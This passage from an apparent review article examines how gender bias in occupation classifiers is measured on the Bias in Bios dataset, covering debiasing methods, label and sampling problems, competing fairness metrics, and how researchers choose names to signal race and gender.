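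Matching lowered the score of a simple word-based classifier only from 0.88 to 0.85. Removing names and other identifiers lowered it to 0.78, and removing words such as "waitress" lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies as well barely changed it. A more capable language model, BigBird, scored 0.82 on the same stripped résumés. Broad differences in qualifications and skills therefore explain little of the remaining gender information. Narrower specialisms could explain more, because the study sorted fields of study into only five categories, including "other".

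The words that BigBird relied on most support several explanations. Some seem to reflect differences in how men and women describe themselves, with "collaboratively" and "diligently" pointing to women and "aggressively" and "technically" to men. Others seem to reflect differences in the work itself, with "pediatric" and "secretarial" pointing to women and "forklift" to men. "Ballet" and "scout" fit neither of these explanations.

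Cheng, De-Arteaga, Mackey and Kalai (2021) give more direct evidence on self-description in *Social Norm Bias*, because they compared women with other women. They trained a model to estimate how likely a scrubbed biography was to be a woman's, weighting the data so that occupation did not help predict gender. Then, among the women in each occupation, they compared this "femininity" score with the probability that an occupation classifier gave to the woman's real job. In mostly male occupations, women with more feminine biographies tended to get lower probabilities. The relation between score and probability tended to be more positive in occupations with a higher percentage of women, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for bag of words, 0.85 for word embeddings and 0.46 for BERT.

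Those three classifiers had no TPR gap because the researchers had set a different threshold for each gender. This equalises the rates but doesn't change how the women rank against each other, so a woman who writes in a more masculine way can still outrank a female colleague.

Some of this could be legitimate use of job vocabulary. "Computer" counts as slightly masculine, for example, but it is also a good clue that someone is a software engineer. Cheng and Mackey recalculated the femininity scores without the words that both women and men in an occupation use unusually often. The correlations fell to 0.52 for bag of words, 0.60 for word embeddings and −0.04 for BERT. Cheng and Mackey report that the same trends remain, but this is true only of the two older methods. The association disappeared for BERT, so job-related words may account for all of it.

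### Removing gender from inside the model

Parasurama and Sedoc removed up to 40,000 of the words that best predicted gender, and BigBird's gender-prediction score fell to 0.54. But they didn't retrain BigBird after each deletion, and a retrained model might have used other clues. They also trained a second model to predict which applicants got a callback, and its performance began to decline once the gender-prediction score fell below about 0.7.

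Other researchers leave the text alone and try to remove gender from the numbers that a model computes from it. Bias in Bios suits this work because it is large and records both gender and occupation, so a researcher can check whether the gender information has gone and the occupation information has survived. *Null It Out* introduced one of the best-known methods, iterative nullspace projection. It begins with a vector $x$, the list of numbers that represents a biography, and trains a linear classifier with weights $w$ to guess gender from it. It then subtracts the part of $x$ that this classifier uses:

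$$x' = x - \frac{w^\top x}{w^\top w}\,w$$

For example, if $x$ is (3, 4) and $w$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The score $w^\top x'$ is now zero for every biography, so that classifier can no longer predict gender. A new classifier may still predict gender from the remaining numbers, so the method repeats the training and subtraction. The researchers used 100 rounds for bag of words, 150 for fastText and 300 for BERT, and then retrained the occupation classifier on the resulting vectors.

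| | RMS gap (points) | Accuracy | Correlation with percentage of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 20.3 → 12.4 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| fastText | 18.4 → 8.9 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 18.4 → 9.5 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.883 → 0.470 |

For fastText and BERT, the RMS gap roughly halved, but accuracy fell by more than five points. With fastText vectors, the correlation also fell well below the 0.71 that De-Arteaga and colleagues got by scrubbing, even though these texts still contained names and pronouns.

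The method removes only the gender information that a linear classifier can use. In a separate experiment on the vectors of single words, a linear classifier's accuracy at guessing gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen subtraction hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the method's repeated subtractions, and cast doubt on whether the extra rounds remove subtler forms of bias.

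Newer methods change the vectors less but also reduce the gap less. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) tested three of them on all 28 occupations. Accuracy hardly changed with two, but the gap score fell only from 14.2 to between 12.1 and 13.3. When the final layer was retrained, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

One likely reason is that a TPR gap compares women and men within an occupation. *Null It Out* points out that a method can hide gender across a whole dataset and still leave it visible among nurses, for example. The paper therefore trains each round's gender classifier on the people in one randomly chosen occupation.

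### A training set where gender and occupation coincide

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used the dataset for a more artificial test in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They kept only professors and nurses, and built a training set in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier can do equally well on this set by learning either occupation or gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that had learned gender would be right only half the time.

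The SHIFT method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of many "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often tell what each one responds to. The researchers trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and found the 67 features that most affected its answers. They read the texts in which each feature was most active, judged that 55 of the features, many of them about gender, had nothing to do with the job, and switched those off.

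| Results on the balanced test set | Occupation correct | Answer matches gender | Occupation correct, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. After the intervention and retraining, which used no additional labelled biographies, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data from the start.

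This soon became a standard exercise. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, automated it and scored the result as

$$S = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

where the three accuracies are those of the classifier with features switched off, the original classifier and the one trained on balanced data. The figures above would give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same score to compare autoencoders. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extended the professor and nurse test to the much larger Gemma-2-9B, and reported accuracy comparable to SHIFT's, with answers that matched gender about half the time.

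*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, argues that the exercise is too easy. Its author deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the one-sided training set and trained an ordinary classifier on an early layer of the same small model. The classifier got 93.7% of occupations right, and 89.2% in the worst group, which matches SHIFT with retraining. A classifier trained the same way on the layer Marks and colleagues used got 86.5%. The post also found that 10 of the 55 features respond to individual tokens before the model has processed any context. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6%, so most of SHIFT's improvement could have come from ignoring words like "she".

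SHIFT still has one advantage over deletion. Deleting pronouns requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem, whereas Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT so that a person could discover an unwanted signal by inspecting the features.

Scrubbing works on this set but leaves large gaps in the full dataset, probably because professors and nurses are so easy to tell apart. One biography quoted in the post mentions a doctorate in electrical engineering, and another mentions years at a burn treatment centre. Such details are enough to identify the occupation once the pronouns are gone. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) had the same difficulty when pairing a mostly male occupation with a mostly female one. Job vocabulary predicted the occupation so well that the researchers had to mislabel a quarter of the training biographies before gender became a comparably useful clue.

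A high score on such a set therefore shows that a method can remove a strong, obvious gender signal without losing the information that distinguishes two very different jobs. It is poor evidence that the method would close the gaps among all 28 occupations, where some gendered words also describe the work and many mistakes involve similar jobs. Surgeon and physician would make a harder test because their biographies share so much vocabulary that a word like "husband" is more likely to determine the prediction.

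## How far can a Bias in Bios score be trusted?

Every TPR gap compares a model's answers with two labels, an occupation and a gender, that a program extracted from web pages. The final score also depends on which and how many biographies the researchers tested, and on how they combined the 28 gaps into one number, so two models that behave alike can get very different scores.

### What the labels record

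The occupation label is the job title that followed "is a" or "is an" in the opening sentence, and the rest of the text doesn't always support it. One entry in De-Arteaga and colleagues' dataset is labelled "journalist", but it describes a woman who has a degree in English and journalism and works as an office administrator at her church. She may well have introduced herself as a journalist, but a model that named the job described in the text would be marked wrong, and "office administrator" isn't one of the 28 occupations in the dataset.

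Other entries seem to come from directories. Part of a psychologist's entry lists the insurers she accepts and says she is taking new patients, which could equally describe a dentist. Another entry gives a man's practice address and his number in a US register of health care providers. The subjects probably didn't write these texts, so a directory's staff or software may have chosen the pronoun that the dataset uses to infer gender.

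The dataset also gives each person only one occupation. A surgeon who teaches at a medical school could open a biography with "is a surgeon" or "is a professor", and every surgeon is also a physician. If the model picks an accurate title that differs from the label, the test counts an error. A classifier trained on the dataset can learn which title such people usually put first, but a chatbot answering zero-shot has no such examples to learn from, so some of its apparent mistakes may be reasonable answers.

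Such errors affect the gap mainly when they are more common for one gender. Suppose a model always names the job that the text supports, and this matches the label for 95% of the men in an occupation and 85% of the women. The measured gap will be −10 points, even though the model treated everyone alike. If the match were 90% for both, the gap would be zero and only accuracy would fall. A researcher could check for this by asking people to name the occupation from a few hundred of the same texts. If their answers also showed a gap, that would suggest the labels or the texts were the cause, though the readers might have biases of their own.

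Bias in Bios labels gender with only two values, so its scores can't measure how a model treats people whose biographies use "they".

### Who is in the sample

Professors, physicians and attorneys make up 48% of the biographies, so overall accuracy depends heavily on those three occupations. A program that answered "professor" every time would be right about 30% of the time.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to gender bias. *roberta bios biased*, a classifier published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is biased on purpose. For every occupation in which one gender made up more than 65% of the people, its developer deleted the other gender's biographies from the training data, so the training data included no female surgeons. The classifier still labeled 85.4% of the original test set correctly, about one percentage point less than the RoBERTa classifier in Jourdan's thesis, which was trained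 on data with the real gender balance.

The biographies were collected between 2014 and 2018, and the vocabulary of jobs such as software engineer and the share of women in those jobs may have changed since.

### Several datasets with one name

Researchers who report a result "on Bias in Bios" haven't all used the same texts. De-Arteaga and colleagues originally released code for rebuilding the dataset from the web archive, and copies have differed in size. Many researchers now download a ready-made copy that the Laboratoire Hubert Curien (LabHC), a French research laboratory, put on Hugging Face. LabHC also published a much smaller version, *Bias_in_Bios_stratify*.

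| | Training | Development | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2019 | 258,370 | 39,635 | 99,335 | 397,340 |
| LabHC's full copy | 257,478 | 39,642 | 99,069 | 396,189 |
| LabHC's reduced version | about 100,000 | about 2,000 | about 2,000 | about 104,000 |

According to its description, the full copy is slightly smaller than the original because 5,557 biographies were unavailable, but it is only 1,151 short of the published total. The description attributes this version to the work that introduced iterative nullspace projection, but the copy doesn't match that dataset either, which had 393,423 biographies. The figure of 5,557 probably comes from that earlier dataset, where the missing biographies were counted from a starting total of about 399,000.

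A difference of 0.3% hardly matters for overall accuracy, but it could matter for an occupation with a few dozen women in the test set if several of their biographies are missing. The full copy's development set is also seven biographies larger than the original, so the copy can't be the original splits with some entries removed. Anyone who trains a classifier on one version and tests it on another should check that no biography appears in both the training and test data.

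### Has the model already read the answers?

Common Crawl is a standard source of training text for language models, so a model may have been trained on the web pages the biographies came from, including the opening sentences that state the jobs. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the fastText word vectors in their study also came from Common Crawl, though from a different part of it. Those vectors hold only general information about words, but a large language model can sometimes reproduce whole passages. LabHC's copy of the dataset is a less likely source of leaked answers because it stores each occupation as a number.

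If a model remembers the occupation for a share $m$ of the people in a group, and works out the rest as it would for a new text, its TPR becomes

$$\mathrm{TPR}' = m + (1-m)\,\mathrm{TPR}$$

A model might correctly identify 60% of female surgeons and 80% of male surgeons from biographies it hasn't seen before. If it has memorised 30% of the biographies in each group, the rates rise to 72% and 86%, and the gap shrinks from −20 to −14 points. If it has memorised 10% of the women's biographies and 40% of the men's, perhaps because other sites copied the men's pages more often, the rates are 64% and 88%, and the gap grows to −24 points. Overlap with the training data therefore raises accuracy, but can either shrink or widen the gap.

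How much this affects any particular model is an open question, but researchers could test it by showing the model the first half of a biography and checking whether it reproduces the second half word for word. A better check would be to collect new biographies by running the same search pattern on web pages published after the model's training data ended, then compare the gaps on the new biographies with those on the originals. The newer pages would bring a different problem, since chatbots will have written some of them.

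### How much of a gap is chance?

A TPR based on a few people is imprecise. If a model recognises women in an occupation at a true rate $p_w$ and men at a true rate $p_m$, and the test set has $n_w$ women and $n_m$ men, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its random error) is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_w(1-p_w)}{n_w} + \frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m}}$$

With 20 women, 200 men and a true rate of 70% for both, this is $\sqrt{0.0105 + 0.00105}$, or about 0.11. About one test in three would show a gap of more than ten percentage points in one direction or the other, even though the model has no true gap. Nearly all of the error comes from having only 20 women, so adding more men would barely help.

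Random errors partly cancel in an average of signed gaps, but they inflate an RMS gap. On average, a squared measured gap equals the squared true gap plus the squared standard error:

$$E\big[\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}_y^{\,2}\big] = \mathrm{Gap}_y^2 + \mathrm{SE}_y^2$$

If all 28 occupations were like the one in the example, a model with no gender gap in any of them would get an RMS gap of about 11 points. A model with a true RMS gap of 10 points would get about 15.

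The next table applies the formula to test sets of different sizes. It uses the occupation shares in LabHC's full copy and the gender imbalances that Proskurina and colleagues report. The calculation assumes a true rate of 70% for everybody.

| Biographies tested | Surgeons (women / men) | SE of surgeon gap | Rappers (women / men) | SE of rapper gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,335 | 497 / 2,910 | 2 points | 34 / 317 | 8 points |
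| 30,000 | 150 / 879 | 4 points | 10 / 95 | 15 points |
| 2,000 | 10 / 59 | 16 points | 1 / 6 | 49 points |

The 2019 bag-of-words classifier's surgeon gap is −16.5 points on the full test set. That is about seven standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With only 2,000 biographies, the standard error would be about as large as the gap. For rappers, the margin of error is about 16 points either way even on the full test set.

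Researchers can estimate how much noise an RMS gap contains by shuffling the gender labels among the people in each occupation, recomputing the gap, and repeating this a thousand times. Shuffling removes any real link between gender and the model's answers, so the average of these scores is the gap that chance alone produces. An RMS gap of 15 is well above chance if the shuffled average is 3, but close to chance if it is 14.

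### Two hundred models

Jourdan, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, measured this instability. They drew 50 random samples from the dataset at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies). Every sample had the same share of each gender in each occupation as the full data. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on 70% of each sample and tested it on the other 30%, using the same architecture and training settings every time.

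Most of the models had a lower true positive rate (TPR) for female surgeons than for male ones, but with samples of 10,000 and 20,000 biographies, some had a higher TPR for women. For physicians, most had a higher TPR for women, but some trained on small samples had a higher TPR for men. A sample of 10,000 contains only 51 female surgeons, about 15 of them in the test portion. A company that trained and tested one model on a dataset of that size could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which gender was at a disadvantage.

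These results vary because each new sample changed both the training data and the people in the test. With a finished chatbot, only the people in the test change, so its score varies less than a newly trained classifier's for the same number of test biographies, but the formula above still applies in full.

Jourdan and colleagues often could not score occupations with few biographies. When they compared the variability of their measures across all sample sizes, they left out 15 of the 28 occupations, because the model had assigned no women or no men to each of these in at least one sample. Even with 120,000 biographies, they left out paralegals, DJs and rappers. An RMS gap over the remaining occupations would not be comparable with one over all 28.

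### Measures that disagree

Jourdan and colleagues computed two other gaps for the same models. The group parity gap compares the share of all women whom the model labels as surgeons with the share of all men, whatever their real jobs. The predictive parity gap compares how often the surgeon label is correct for the women and for the men who receive it. For several occupations, including nurse, attorney, architect, poet and software engineer, the measures differed in direction for the same models.

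Removing gender cues, by calling everyone Camille and giving everyone the same gender's pronouns, made the disagreement clearer. The models then labelled more women as surgeons. Some were surgeons, which shrank the TPR gap, but others weren't, which made the label less reliable for women and widened the predictive parity gap. For physicians, women already had the higher TPR, and removing the cues increased their lead. The two gaps moved in opposite directions in 14 occupations, so an auditor who looked at only one could report that the change had reduced bias or increased it, depending on which gap they chose.

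For small datasets, Jourdan and colleagues recommend the group parity gap, which varied least between samples. This recommendation is doubtful, partly because surgeons are about 3% of the dataset, so the gap compares small shares, which vary by small amounts. The measure also doesn't separate a classifier's errors from differences already in the dataset. About 1% of the women and about 5% of the men in the dataset are surgeons, so a classifier that made no mistakes would have a gap of −4.3 points for surgeons. Jourdan and colleagues read a negative gap as discrimination against women, but here it would only reflect who is in the dataset.

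### A score that a perfect classifier fails

The same problem affects the largest recent comparison of models on unaltered biographies. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) tested methods for choosing between models while answers are still coming in. One test case was a set of 16 open models with 0.36 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 30,000 random biographies from the test split and a list of the 28 occupations, without any training examples, and forced it to choose one occupation from the list for each biography.

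Their gender score is the total variation distance between the occupations predicted for women and those predicted for men:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\big|P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{women}) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{men})\big|$$

This is half the sum of the absolute group parity gaps. It is zero if the model assigns each occupation to the same share of women as of men, and 100% if it never assigns the same occupation to both a woman and a man. The formula doesn't use people's real occupations.

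A perfect classifier predicts everybody's real job, so its distance equals the real difference between women's and men's jobs in the dataset. Nurses, for example, make up 9.4% of the women and 0.8% of the men, a difference of 8.6 points. Each gender's shares add up to 100%, so the differences in occupations where women have the larger share add up to the same total as those where men do, and the distance is that total. Ten of the mostly male occupations, including surgeon, architect and photographer, contribute 14.4 points, so a perfect classifier's distance is at least that large.

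| | TV distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Always answers "professor"* | 0% | 30.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 13.3% | 28.7% |
| *Perfect classifier* | at least 14.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 66.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | 23.5% | 74.6% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 24.3% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.7% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.3% | 47.1% |
| OLMo2-7B | 28.7% | 56.8% |

The two rows in italics follow from the make-up of the dataset, and the other seven are results from Kher and colleagues. SmolLM2-1.7B has the smallest distance of all 16 models, so a selection method that puts all the weight on this kind of fairness should choose it. But it is less accurate than a program that always predicts "professor", and its distance is smaller than a perfect classifier's could be. Its distance is so small because its errors hide real differences between the women and men in the dataset.

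Unfair errors can also leave the distance unchanged. If a model labeled 50 female surgeons as physicians and 50 female physicians as surgeons, the number of women predicted in each occupation would stay the same, and so would the distance. The TPR for women would still fall in both occupations.

The measure can be useful to someone who wants job advertisements to reach women and men equally, and who might want a small distance even if it means lower accuracy. But it can't show whether these models recognise female surgeons as often as male ones. Kher and colleagues report only accuracy and distance for each model, so readers can't work this out from their results.

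### Reading the current scores

The number of permitted answers also greatly affects the score. Proskurina and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a choice of two related occupations, and it was right 83.4% of the time before any further training. Kher and colleagues had the instruction-tuned version of the same model choose among 28 occupations, and it was right 47.1% of the time. Random guessing would score 50% on the two-way test and under 4% on the other, so 83.4% is less impressive than it looks. A two-way test also misses some mistakes. If a model tends to take female surgeons for professors, a test that offers only "surgeon" and "physician" will not detect it.

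| | Model | Permitted answers | Accuracy | Gender score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proskurina and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 83.4% | 10.32 (average of squared gaps) |
| Kher and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-tuned | 28 | 47.1% | 28.3 (TV distance) |
| *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* | Llama 3.1 8B | not stated here | 72.4% | 6.05 (gap), 28.50 (RMS gap) |
| *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* | Llama 3.2 3B | not stated here | 71.5% | 4.50 (gap), 25.61 (RMS gap) |

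The gender scores in the last column can't be compared across papers, and one is hard to interpret even on its own. Proskurina and colleagues describe their score of 10.32 as the average of the squared gaps and don't mention taking a square root. If the gaps were in percentage points, the typical gap is about 3 points. If the gaps were fractions and the result was multiplied by 100, the typical gap is about 32 points. If Proskurina and colleagues did take the root, as other papers do, it is 10.32 points. Scores within the paper can still be compared, since they presumably all use the same formula.

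Chance may have inflated Llama 3.1's RMS gap of 28.5 points, so the result is weak evidence that this newer model is more biased than BERT, for which researchers measured a gap of 18.4 in 2020. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* used LabHC's reduced dataset, which it describes only as a "lightweight version", and doesn't say which part it scored. If it scored the test split, it used about 2,000 biographies, with only about one male dietitian, one male paralegal, one male yoga teacher, one female DJ and one female rapper. A TPR based on one person can only be 0% or 100%. If the true rate were 70% for everyone, chance in these five occupations would be enough to produce an RMS gap of about 20 points, even if the other 23 gaps were zero.

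However, the same paper contains evidence against this explanation. It reports an RMS gap of 6.53 for a version of Llama 3.1 with some of its internal values altered, at almost the same accuracy (71.2%). With single people in five occupations, a score that low would require the model to get nearly everyone right, or nearly everyone wrong, in each of the five. That is possible but unlikely. The researchers probably scored a larger part of the dataset, in which case much of the 28.5 is a real difference between women and men. The number of women and men in each occupation would show which explanation is correct.

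It is also unclear how the 6.05 was calculated. The paper defines it as the difference in TPR between men and women, but Llama 3.1 was right for 76.4% of the women and 69.2% of the men, a difference of 7.2 points. The published figure may instead be an average over occupations. The model was right more often for women overall, but with an RMS gap of 28.5, some occupations must have very large gaps. The summary scores don't show which occupations these are or whether the model did worse for men or women in them.

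All of these models are small by late-2026 standards, so the scores are weak evidence about the large commercial chatbots most people use.

### What a comparable report must state

A reader can compare two Bias in Bios results only if both reports give the following:

- The version of the dataset, the split, and the number of women and men tested in each occupation.
- Whether the biographies kept their names and pronouns. (Some tests put new names into the texts, which measures something else.)
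- The exact prompt, the permitted answers, and how the researchers counted an answer that wasn't on the list.
- The formula for the score, its unit, and which gender's rate they subtracted from the other's.
- A margin of error for each gap, and the RMS gap that remains after shuffling the gender labels.
- The exact model, the date when its training data ended, and any check for biographies it had already seen.

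The most useful addition would be two tables, one for women and one for men, that count how often the model predicted each occupation for people in each real occupation. Each table would have 28 rows and 28 columns, small enough for an appendix. Readers could use these counts to calculate the TPR gaps, the RMS gap, both parity gaps and the distance between predicted occupations. They can't use an RMS gap alone to recover the results for a single occupation, such as surgeon.

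## How are names chosen to signal gender and race?

In a name-substitution test, the researcher supplies names that signal each gender or race, so the test depends on the list of names rather than on anybody's real gender or race. Researchers usually get the list by filtering a public database, and each filter changes which people the result is about.

### From a database to 320 names

*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* needed 40 first names for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. Its researchers went about it like this:

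1. They took a database of 136,000 first names that gives, for each name, the share of bearers who are White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or something else.
2. They looked up each name in US Social Security records, divided the number of women or men registered under it by the total, and assigned the gender with a share of at least 0.5.
3. They dropped names with fewer than 200 appearances in the database, which removes at least two-thirds of them.
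4. They kept the names for which one group made up at least 0.9 of the bearers.
5. They drew 40 of the remaining names at random for each combination of gender and group.

The resulting names include Brett and Heather for White people, Deshawn and Lakisha for Black people, Alejandro and Xiomara for Hispanic people, and Duc and Linh for Asian people.

Too few Hispanic men's names and Asian names of either gender passed step 4, so the researchers took ten of the Hispanic men's names and half of the Asian names from a second database. They also lowered the threshold to 0.8 for the Asian names.

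### Whom each source leaves out

The larger database comes from *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023), which uses name counts from the voter files of six Southern states, where more than 90% of voters report their own race. The smaller one comes from *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018), which uses name counts from mortgage applications that also record self-reported race. Elder and Hayes (2023) had people rate names instead. The US Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of surnames but not of first names.

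| Source | What it covers | Who is missing or scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security baby names | First names by sex, without race | People born abroad |
| Tzioumis | 4,250 first names, from applications in 2007 and 2010 | People who don't apply for mortgages (the sample is 82.3% White and 4.2% Black) |
| Rosenman and colleagues | 136,000 first names, from files of 2018 to 2021 | Children, non-citizens, unregistered adults and people in the other 44 states |
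| Census surnames, 2010 | 162,253 surnames with at least 100 bearers | The 10% or so of people with rarer surnames |
| Elder and Hayes | First names that people rated | Bearers of names outside the rated set |

Census surnames are a good signal of Hispanic background but a poor one of being Black. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) reports that only nine of the 1,000 most common US surnames belong mostly to Black people. A married woman may also have taken her husband's surname. Most lists for testing language models therefore use first names.

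A first name can have fewer bearers than its count suggests. Rosenman and colleagues combined seven voter files for each state, so a voter who stayed registered throughout is counted seven times. Their minimum of 25 appearances can mean as few as four people, and 43% of their first names have fewer than 50 appearances. About 65% of the voters with a recorded race are White, so if a name had four bearers and no connection to race, there would still be an 18% chance that all four were White, which is why step 3 matters. Even 200 appearances may represent only 29 people.

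Tzioumis required at least 30 observations per name, but also included names with 15 to 29 if everyone with the name belonged to the same group. For example, Takashi is on the list because all 17 applicants with that name were Asian.

Some researchers rank the names instead of setting a threshold. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, took the 50 most strongly associated names for each gender and race from three of these sources. The three lists barely overlap, and no name is on all three for any group:

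| | Some of the Black men's names | Some of the White men's names |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | Jadarius, Tyquan, Mamadou | Colt, Brody, Yitzchok |
| Mortgage applications | Percy, Roosevelt, Ulysses | Stavros, Shlomo, Seamus |
| People's ratings | Andre, Jamal, Leonel | Greg, Todd, Tim |

Ranking names by strength of association tends to select unusual ones. Stavros and Shlomo belong almost entirely to White people, but they suggest Greek or Jewish origins more than being White. The names ranked by people's ratings are more familiar, but there seem to have been too few strong candidates. The Black names in that ranking include Leonel and Mayra, which *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* uses as Hispanic names.

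### The same name in two populations

The share of a name's bearers who are Black depends on how common the name is among Black people and on how many Black people there are. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

$$P(\text{Black}\mid\text{name}) = \frac{P(\text{name}\mid\text{Black})\,P(\text{Black})}{\sum_{r} P(\text{name}\mid r)\,P(r)}$$

where the sum runs over all racial groups $r$. Suppose that 1% of Black people and 0.1% of White people have a certain name, and nobody else does. A population of 100,000 that is 12% Black and 60% White contains 120 Black people and 60 White people with that name. The probability that a bearer is Black is 120/180, or 0.67. In a profession of 100,000 that is 5% Black and 75% White, the numbers are 50 and 75, and the probability falls to 0.40. The name is ten times as common among Black people in both cases, yet in the profession most of its bearers are White.

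The two main databases differ in this way. Rosenman and colleagues found that their database and the mortgage data mostly matched on how common each name is within a racial group. But the mortgage data gave considerably lower probabilities that a person with a given name is Black, largely because so few of the mortgage applicants were Black. One remedy, from *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2022), is to reweight the mortgage counts so that each group's total matches the census before computing each name's racial shares.

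Reweighting can match the population of the whole country but not of every occupation. The profession in the example resembles US surgeons, who were 5.7% Black and 75% White in the 2023 labour statistics. Someone who knew those figures would be less confident that a name belonged to a Black person if it appeared in a surgeon's biography than in a social worker's. A language model may make a similar adjustment, so the same list of names could signal race more strongly in some occupations than in others. The calculation also assumes that Black surgeons are as likely to have the name as other Black people, which is doubtful for names that are more common in some social classes than in others.

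### What a threshold of 0.9 demands

Written as odds, Bayes' theorem shows how distinctive a name must be to pass a threshold. For a group $g$,

$$\frac{P(g\mid\text{name})}{1-P(g\mid\text{name})} = \frac{P(g)}{1-P(g)} \times \frac{P(\text{name}\mid g)}{P(\text{name}\mid\text{not } g)}$$

The last fraction is how many times as common the name is inside the group as outside it. A threshold of 0.9 sets the left side to at least 9. With the racial make-up of the voter files, the requirement works out as follows:

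| Group | Share of voters with a recorded race | How many times as common the name must be in the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | 65% | 5 |
| Black | 23% | 31 |
| Hispanic | 8% | 100 |
| Asian | 1.7% | 530 |

The same threshold is about a hundred times stricter for Asian names than for White ones, which probably explains why *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* ran short of Asian names. In the mortgage data, where 6.3% of applicants are Asian, a threshold of 0.8 requires a name to be only about 60 times as common among Asian applicants as among other applicants, so the two halves of the study's Asian list met very different standards.

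A threshold of 0.8 would be useless for choosing White names from the mortgage data. Since 82.3% of the applicants are White, a name equally common in every group would pass.

Lower thresholds have a different problem, because at 0.5 a name with 51% female bearers counts as female just as much as one with 99%. For most names in a survey of perceptions, Gaddis counted a name as Black if more than half of the New York children with that name had Black mothers. Among four names that earlier audits had used to signal Black applicants, that share was 84% for Latoya and 80% for Jamal, but only 61% for Leroy and 56% for Keisha.

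A high threshold gives a clearer signal but covers fewer people. Among children born in New York between 1994 and 2012, only 18.9% of the Black children had a name that Black mothers gave more often than white mothers did. Tzioumis checked the mortgage list against 20,000 other applicants and found that most of the Black applicants had first names whose Black share was below 20%. A test with names like Deshawn and Lakisha shows how a model responds to strongly marked names, which most Black Americans don't have.

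### Identity, perception and inference

All these probabilities describe how a name's bearers identify, or how their mothers do. Researchers could also use a name to measure how other people perceive the bearer, or what a model infers about them. Field and colleagues distinguish racial identity from "observed race", the race others take someone to be, and think observed race is often appropriate for studying discrimination.

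In a correspondence audit, the applicant is fictitious and has no racial identity, so an employer can discriminate by race only by forming an impression from the résumé. The test therefore works only if employers associate the name with the intended race. When a language model makes the decision, the test depends on what the model infers from the name. That inference does not have to appear in the answer, and it may be only an association between the name and words that often occur near it.

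The race and gender of the people who have a name still matter for working out who is affected. If a model gave worse answers to people called Keisha merely because the name is rare in its training text, race wouldn't be the reason, but Black women would still receive more than their share of the worse answers. A researcher needs to know who has the name to show that the model disadvantages Black women, and also needs evidence about what the model associates with the name to show that it does so because of race.

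### How people read the names

Gaddis found 89 correspondence audits since 1970 that used names to signal race. Only 17.5% had first tested how people perceived the names. Another 37.5% reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a list published in 2005, and 10% gave no explanation of their choice.

To check the assumption, Gaddis ran a survey experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each of 7,881 respondents in the United States saw 20 of 200 first names, some with surnames, and said which race they associated with each. With the New York birth records, Gaddis could choose names that had nearly the same share of Black mothers but differed in the mothers' education. For example, about 92% of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did about 92% of those named Jabari, but 12.8% of DaQuans' mothers had at least some college education,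 compared with 56.8% of Jabaris'.

Respondents were less likely to perceive a name as Black if Black mothers with more education tended to choose it. Jalen and Nia, for example, were weaker signals than DaShawn and Tanisha. The share of people with a name who are Black is therefore an imperfect guide to whether others perceive the name as Black. The respondents were not employers, and people on the site tend to be younger and more educated than other Americans, so the exact rates may not apply to recruiters.

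Weak signals make discrimination look smaller than it is. Suppose that perceiving an applicant as Black lowers the callback rate by $\delta$ points, that a share $b$ of employers perceive the Black names as Black, and that a share $w$ perceive the white names as Black. If the names have no other effect, the measured gap is

$$(b-w)\,\delta$$

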